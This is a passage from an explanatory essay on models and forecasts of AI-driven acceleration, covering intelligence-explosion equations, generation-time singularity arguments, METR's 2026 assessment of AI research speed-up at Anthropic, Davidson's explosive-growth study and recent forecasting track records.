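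Even the US figures provide little support for the equation. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could not rule out that m is zero, in which case extra research input would have no effect. Research input and productivity rose together so closely that the 67 yearly figures give about as much information on the separate values of m and b as three independent figures would.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed that such an explosion had a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress. A later forum post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, described the evidence that m exceeds b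 as suggestive but highly uncertain, with weak data and misspecified models.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

The model also assumes that research needs only labour. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which uses computing power that better software does not supply. Suppose research input is L^a E^(1-a), where E is the computing power for experiments and a is the weight of labour. With E fixed, growth accelerates only if a × m is greater than b. If labour and experiments have equal weight (a = 1/2), m must be more than twice b. If research needs them in fixed proportions, extra AI labour eventually stops speeding up research.

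One reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If that compute falls as fast as A rises, the same hardware can run more experiments, and the condition is again that m is greater than b. This reply is convincing for small experiments, but much less so for ideas whose value is only apparent in the largest models, because developers will tend to use the saved compute to make those models larger.

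### The integral that decides whether growth is singular

Ord asks how far these results depend on raising A to a power, which is a convenient choice but only one of many. In general, growth follows dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to get from the starting level A_0 to infinity is

∫ dA/f(A), taken from A_0 to infinity

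A singularity occurs exactly when this integral is finite. If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the integral equals 1. If f(A) is A, the integral is the logarithm of A, which grows without bound, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

The function f(A) = A log A lies between these cases. Here the integral is log(log A), which rises slowly, reaching only 5.4 when A is 10^100, but it has no limit either. The solution is A_0^(e^t), a double exponential, which cannot arise when f is a simple power of A.

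Ord suggests that this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as colleagues share their results. Each researcher's contribution could then rise with the logarithm of A. He accepts that the range of such functions is narrow, and that growth could easily fall outside it if ideas get harder to find.

### Why fixed steps never reach infinity

The range becomes much wider when feedback takes time. An AI model cannot help build its successor until it has been trained, which can take months. Ord calls the time for one full loop the "generation time". The table compares two imaginary sequences of AI systems that both start at an ability of 1.

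| Generation | Steps of one year, each adding the square of current ability | Steps that halve in length, each adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in year 1 | 2 in year 1 |
| 2 | 6 in year 2 | 3 in year 1.5 |
| 3 | 42 in year 3 | 4 in year 1.75 |
| 4 | 1,806 in year 4 | 5 in year 1.875 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 in year 5 | 6 in year 1.94 |
| Limit | Finite at every date | Infinite in year 2 |

If ability starts at 1 and grows continuously at a yearly rate equal to its square, it becomes infinite after one year. If the square is instead added in yearly steps, ability stays finite at every date, because only finitely many steps come before that date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for steeper growth functions, and for steps that shrink over time but never become shorter than some minimum.

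The second sequence improves far less per generation but fits infinitely many generations into two years. Ord proves that a singularity occurs in this setting only if the generation times add up to a finite total and ability also grows without limit as the generations continue.

Generation times that approach zero may not be enough to produce a singularity. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies ability by 2^A. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and gains as small as 1/n per generation are enough for a singularity.

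### Generation time is not doubling time

The doubling time depends on both how long a generation takes and how much each generation improves ability. In the first sequence, every generation takes a year, but the average doubling time in each successive year is 12, 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months, falling towards zero. A shrinking doubling time is therefore evidence of superexponential growth but not of a singularity.

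Ord gives another example, in which the growth rate rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%. If that pattern continued, ability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. No stretch of data can show by itself whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on what happens to growth, or to generation times, all the way to the limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it capable, and the gains would soon run out. He expects growth to speed up while AI shortens generation times, then to continue as a faster exponential once they reach a minimum, and eventually to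 level off.

The proof is sound, but it is of limited use to forecasters because growth can be very fast without a singularity. The first sequence, for example, passes three million in year 5. Ord warns that running research at only ten times its former speed would bring a decade of progress each year. The minimum generation time is more useful because it limits how fast ability can grow. If each generation doubles ability and none takes less than a month, ability can grow at most about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

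### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI research has started to speed itself up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment.

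METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

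Including models from every developer reduced the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because the scores understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its rivals do. The difference is too large to treat "twice as fast" as a precise measurement. Speed here is also measured in index points, and another scale could give a different multiple.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against the worry about computing power.

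Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's judgement still deserves weight, since its staff saw the data and Anthropic did not pay them, but the 80% is an informed guess. A doubled pace also does not show that the pace is still rising, because a single jump to a new steady rate could produce the same average.

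METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

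### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts with two sources of progress, more computing power for training and better software. If each used to contribute half, and total progress doubles while computing power grows as before, software must contribute three times as much as it did before. If software used to contribute two-thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

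Better software in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speed-up.

Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Before AI contributed much, companies made up for this by steadily hiring more people and buying more computing power. Sustaining a faster pace requires labour to grow faster, so the increase in labour must be larger after several months than at the start. Cotra settles on a roughly tenfold increase but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, which is worth far more than having ten times as many employees.

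The implied increase in labour depends heavily on the value chosen from METR's range of 1.3 to 3. If software contributed half of earlier progress and labour has the same weight as experiments, the range implies about 2.6 to 25 times as much labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. The increase also depends on labour's weight. A 2.5-fold rise in software progress requires about 4 times as much labour if that weight is two-thirds, and about 16 times as much if it is one-third.

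Cotra cites as support informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold, but this evidence is weak. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026, it gave little weight to a staff survey because of its sample size and framing, and because earlier METR research had found such answers hard to calibrate.

Code output provides a separate check. In a METR note from July 2026, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its researchers were producing eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of their time and had a weight of one half in research output, their total output would have risen by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This estimate counts only AI's help with coding, so the full increase could be larger. But it assumes that the new code is as valuable as the old. A commenter on Kwa's post objected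 that faster coding had let their team test more product ideas without finding good ones more often. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Cotra then considers what happens if the speed-up compounds, with better models making researchers faster and faster researchers making better models. The simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but it requires more than a large speed-up today. The difficulty of finding new ideas, which Cotra uses to raise her estimate of labour, also works against further acceleration. Whether the compounding outweighs this difficulty depends on the same comparison between m and b, adjusted for experiments, that researchers have not been able to settle.

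### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecast within days of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In forecasts the group had published from its own model less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance, even under the most aggressive assumptions, those of Daniel Kokotajlo.

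The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. It means a system that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

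They compared several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in labour | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each extra index point on research | July or December 2027 |
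| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's earlier model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Davidson's simple model estimates about a year until superintelligence, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Whether they can is the main dispute, so the model is useful only for estimating how quickly AI would advance if they can.

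The earliest date in the table comes from running the old model many times with different assumptions and keeping only the runs that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. That speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining runs rely on extreme assumptions. If the model failed because its structure was wrong, selecting runs this way would not correct it. The forecast moved later when the authors also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. They looked for reasons the model had been so far off but reached no strong conclusions.

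The rough agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because three of them depend at least partly on METR's estimate or on staff reports. The forecasters also say that METR's assessment was the largest single influence on their forecast. If the true speed-up were closer to the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, much of the reason for the revision would disappear. Still, several of the extrapolations reach 2027 without assuming any further acceleration from automation, so the forecast does not depend on a singularity.

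Experiments could narrow the disagreement more than further curve-fitting, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues. A company could, for instance, give similar research teams different amounts of AI labour and computing power and compare how much each team improves the same model. That would measure how far AI labour and computing power can replace each other. A commenter on the post would rather study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as any difficulty AI systems have in learning from few examples or continuing to learn as they work.

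## How forecasters and foresight practitioners use or discount these models

The AI 2027 forecasters now rely less on extrapolating an accelerating curve. Their model originally used the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that people strongly disagree about how superexponential this trend should be, which can lead to vastly different dates. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and they have added a method based on AI companies' revenue.

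Other forecasters read a date off an accelerating curve, use the curve to set a starting probability, treat acceleration as one scenario among several, or warn that a current trend cannot last.

### Dates, priors, scenarios and warnings

Davidson used Roodman's model of world output to estimate the first year of growth above 30%. The median was 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. He did not adopt this as his own forecast.

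Davidson also used the long history of economic output to set a prior, the probability a person assigns before looking at the details. The growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only about five hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. From the data alone, he would neither rule out another tenfold rise by 2100 nor confidently expect one.

Scenario writers can describe several possible futures without choosing one curve. In 2026 the OECD described four paths for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Governments can check whether a policy would work in each case.

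Von Foerster used his population curve and its 2026 date as a warning, to argue for smaller families. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, has made a similar argument about exponential growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would grow about 10^70-fold in 8,200 years, a factor larger than the number of atoms in our galaxy. Growth therefore can't stay at 2% forever, but the calculation doesn't show how soon it will change, or whether it will speed up or slow down.

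### Davidson's two histories

Davidson wrote his 2021 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century. He compared US income per person, which has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years with no sign of speeding up, with world output, which has grown at an increasing rate for 10,000 years. He would trust the US record more for the near future, because its data are better, and give the world record more weight for distant dates.

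Davidson then changed two features of Roodman's model. In the original, growth soon returns towards the curve after a slow decade, whereas in Davidson's version slow growth carries over into later periods. He also gave older data less weight, so that an observation from 1820 counts about half as much as one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE about a quarter as much.

Each time output grows by a factor of 1.6, Davidson's model multiplies the growth rate by a ratio drawn at random from past changes. Historically, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average when output doubled.

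In a rough calculation, growth that starts at 3% a year and rises by 40% with each doubling of output passes 30% after seven doublings. The first doubling takes 23 years and all seven take about 75, so explosive growth would begin around 2100. Davidson's full model gives a median date of 2093, half a century later than Roodman's. It also gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens.

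Davidson's final estimate makes little direct use of either curve. Because the link from output to population broke in about 1880, he trusts the accelerating models only if AI can replace human workers. He estimates the chance of explosive growth from three judgements:

- a 45% chance that AI able to do any remote job arrives by 2080
- an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth
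- a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it

Multiplying these gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI brings the total to roughly 30%. Davidson gives about a 40% chance to income per person growing by less than 1.5% a year, 25% to growth of 1.5% to 5%, and 8% to a long period above 5% without explosive growth. (The figures sum to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.) He warns that on another day he might have put explosive growth at 15% or 60%.

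The hyperbola affects this estimate mainly by making theories based on the spread of ideas more believable. The timing comes from AI forecasts, especially Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when the necessary computing power would become affordable. The 45% looks low given AI progress since 2021.

Davidson considered a survey of experts the most compelling evidence against explosive growth. On average, the experts forecast that income per person would grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and none gave even a 10% chance to an average above 6%. But the survey asked about average growth over the whole period, and eighty years of 2% growth followed by ten years of 30% would average only about 4.8%. The answers are therefore weak evidence about whether growth will explode late in the period. The respondents also saw growth figures only for the twentieth century.

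### The reviewers' objections

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the study, thought 30% growth very unlikely. He objected to treating the rise from 0.3% to 3% as a precedent for another tenfold rise, because the ratio depends on the starting rate. If growth was once 0.03%, it has already risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. The historical record is better evidence that growth can rise by about three percentage points, and it includes nothing close to a 30-point rise.

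Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive to ancient data and said he would rely on it less. But he replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who rules out 30% growth because it has never happened. It is a weak argument for expecting 30% growth, because Davidson chose an example in which growth did accelerate. In 1960, the same reasoning would have supported a further large rise in population growth, which was about to peak.

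Jones also doubted that an economy could rebuild itself fast enough to grow 30% a year. At that rate, living standards double in less than three years, so equipment and skills would quickly become obsolete, and their owners would try to block the change. Self-driving cars could replace every driver without making journeys much faster. Davidson replied that large gains might not require much new infrastructure. The average income worldwide was about $10,000 a year, and some people already consumed more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level within 18 years would require about 30% annual growth.

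Another reviewer, the economist Anton Korinek, questioned in *Comments on GWP Growth* whether any historical growth law would continue to hold. He compared economic growth to the size of the largest organisms, which were single cells for billions of years, then multicellular, and eventually dinosaurs. Extrapolating that acceleration would give animals tall enough to reach the moon. Korinek would give some weight to exponential growth, some to superexponential growth, and a significant share to neither continuing.

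He also agreed that growth models cannot predict when AI will replace labour, because they forecast an explosion only after it has done so. He would use them to identify what to watch for, namely whether investment can expand enough of the economy's inputs for growth to feed on itself. This seems the best use of the models, since it relies on their mechanism and doesn't require a reliable singularity date.

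Korinek added that economic output might be the wrong thing to forecast. Gross domestic product counts what people consume and invest. If AI systems mostly supplied one another, their activity could expand enormously while measured human output hardly grew.

### Mixing a steady and an explosive forecast

Someone who finds both exponential and hyperbolic growth plausible can give each a probability, but the resulting forecast depends greatly on how they summarise the two possibilities. For example, output might start at 1 and grow by 2.5% a year at first, with a 90% chance of following the exponential e^(0.025t) and a 10% chance of following the hyperbola 40/(40 - t).

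| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 36 | 2.5 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 39 | 2.7 | 40 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 39.9 | 2.7 | 400 | 42 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 2.7 | Infinite | Infinite | 2.7 |

The median always equals the exponential, because that curve has more than half of the probability. The mean stays close to the exponential for 30 years and then rises to infinity with the hyperbola. It would still be infinite in year 40 if the hyperbola's probability were 1%, or one in a million. A mean forecast is therefore useless near a singularity, and a median forecast doesn't show the one-in-ten chance of an enormous change.

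Reporting the probability of passing a threshold, as Davidson did, is more informative. The hyperbola's growth rate passes 30% late in year 36, so the mixed forecast gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by then.

Forecasters should also update the probabilities as data arrive. If measured output in year 20 is 1.65, exactly on the exponential, and measurement error is typically about 10%, the hyperbola's probability falls from 10% to about 2%. A forecaster who still gives it 10% needs a reason to expect a later break in the trend, such as a new technology.

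### Acceleration in foresight reports

Foresight practitioners help organisations prepare for several possible futures. John Smart gives acceleration an unusually large role in his online guide for them, the *Foresight Guide*. He separates probable, possible and preferable futures, and treats continued exponential progress in computing and miniaturisation as highly probable. A practitioner who follows Smart would therefore start with accelerating technologies and then consider how people might use them.

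Government reports are more cautious. The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) forecasts that technology will develop ever faster over the following two decades. But its five scenarios differ mainly in how countries cooperate and compete, and none depends on a fitted singularity date. The European Commission's research centre lists "accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity" among 14 megatrends. Both describe acceleration in words rather than with a curve that could later prove wrong.

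In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from highly capable systems that behave unpredictably to AI that disappoints. They also differ in who controls the systems, how safe they are and how widely people use them. Like the OECD's four paths, the scenarios include rapid progress as a possibility, not as the likely result of a historical law.

Leaving out the curves is sensible because the dates they predict are so unstable. But a statement that change is "accelerating" is almost impossible to check without a quantity or rate. A report could avoid both problems by naming a measure, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, and describing what a government should do if that measure's doubling time falls below some level.

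### Kurzweil's dated predictions

In 1999 Kurzweil published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019 that others could grade. He based them on his expectation of accelerating progress in computing. He later counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct.

Independent graders scored Kurzweil's predictions much lower than he did. The researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to assess the predictions for 2009, and they rated somewhat under half true or weakly true. When he repeated the exercise for 2019, volunteers rated more than half false. Both results depend on how graders interpret vague predictions and divide long ones, but the gap from Kurzweil's own score is large enough to matter.

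Some of Kurzweil's failed forecasts were more about people's habits than the speed of machines, and a curve for computing power is little help in predicting when people will change how they work. He expected people to produce most text by dictation in 2009 and keyboards to be rare by 2019. Usable dictation software existed well before 2019, but most people kept typing. By contrast, he forecast in 1999 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, by holding a conversation that judges could not tell from a person's. Many researchers at the time thought that date was far too early, but it no longer looks that way.

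### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18.

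| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
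| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher in late 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's explanation of the errors does not require a hyperbola. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also treated a rise in test scores from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, when a doubling from 10% to 20% was the better comparison. Expecting the new exponential to continue would have corrected much of the error, although Todd also regrets giving too little weight to further acceleration.

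The record is less one-sided for some shorter-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, close to the actual 40.7%. The median forecast was too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% against 72.6%), and for the cybersecurity test Cybench (by 20 percentage points). The substantial misses were again underestimates. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

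Todd's result is therefore good evidence against assuming that AI progress will soon return to its pre-2024 pace. It is much weaker evidence for a singularity, because the forecasts cover a short period and many of the measures improved for the same reasons, so one unexpectedly fast trend could have caused several of the misses.

### Distant dates from expert panels

In spring 2026, experts still expected broad automation to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

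These dates are earlier than the panel's overall forecasts because they assume the event happens this century. Superforecasters gave that an 80% chance, and the experts' figure was similar. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which for the experts is in about 2057.

The panel's near-term forecasts already look slow. The median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If AI now succeeds at 80% of tasks that take about six hours, as METR's latest results suggest, it would reach eight hours in early 2027 at the current doubling time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports an earlier finding by the institute that both groups had underestimated progress on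 three other AI tests.

This is a good reason to discount the panel's distant dates, but not to replace them with the 2027 date that Lifland and colleagues give for a superhuman AI researcher. The two forecasts concern different events. An AI that can improve AI models might still fail at some professions, especially those in which success is hard to measure. The panel also answered before METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

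### Institutions and the pace of change

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. In its example from medicine, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but patients won't benefit until the drugs pass clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks.

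Kapoor and colleagues think progress need not stay slow, and they want to study which delays can be removed and reform the institutions responsible. For example, regulators could redesign trials, and researchers could do more of the testing on computers. Two members of the group set out an earlier version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transformed society without becoming independent agents beyond human control.

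Drugs, factories and power plants take years to approve or build, so each cycle of the feedback loop in a growth model takes longer. This delay is a strong objection to forecasts in which output accelerates as soon as AI improves. The objection applies less to research inside an AI company, where a team can test and adopt new software without outside approval.

Kapoor and colleagues have a separate objection to forecasts of self-improving AI. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended work and its performance on the easily checked tasks used in most tests of AI research ability. When they asked leading AI agents to produce research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. Kapoor's team still takes self-improvement seriously and plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

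Recent experience partly supports the argument about institutions. AI capabilities advanced faster than most forecasters predicted, while effects on output and employment remained small, as most expected. But AI revenue grew faster than superforecasters predicted, so not all customers have been slow to adopt AI.

Economists still disagree widely about how much AI will raise economic growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with forecasts of world growth above 30% a year. Much of the gap depends on how many jobs AI can do and how quickly organisations let it do them, and fitting another curve to past output would not settle either question.
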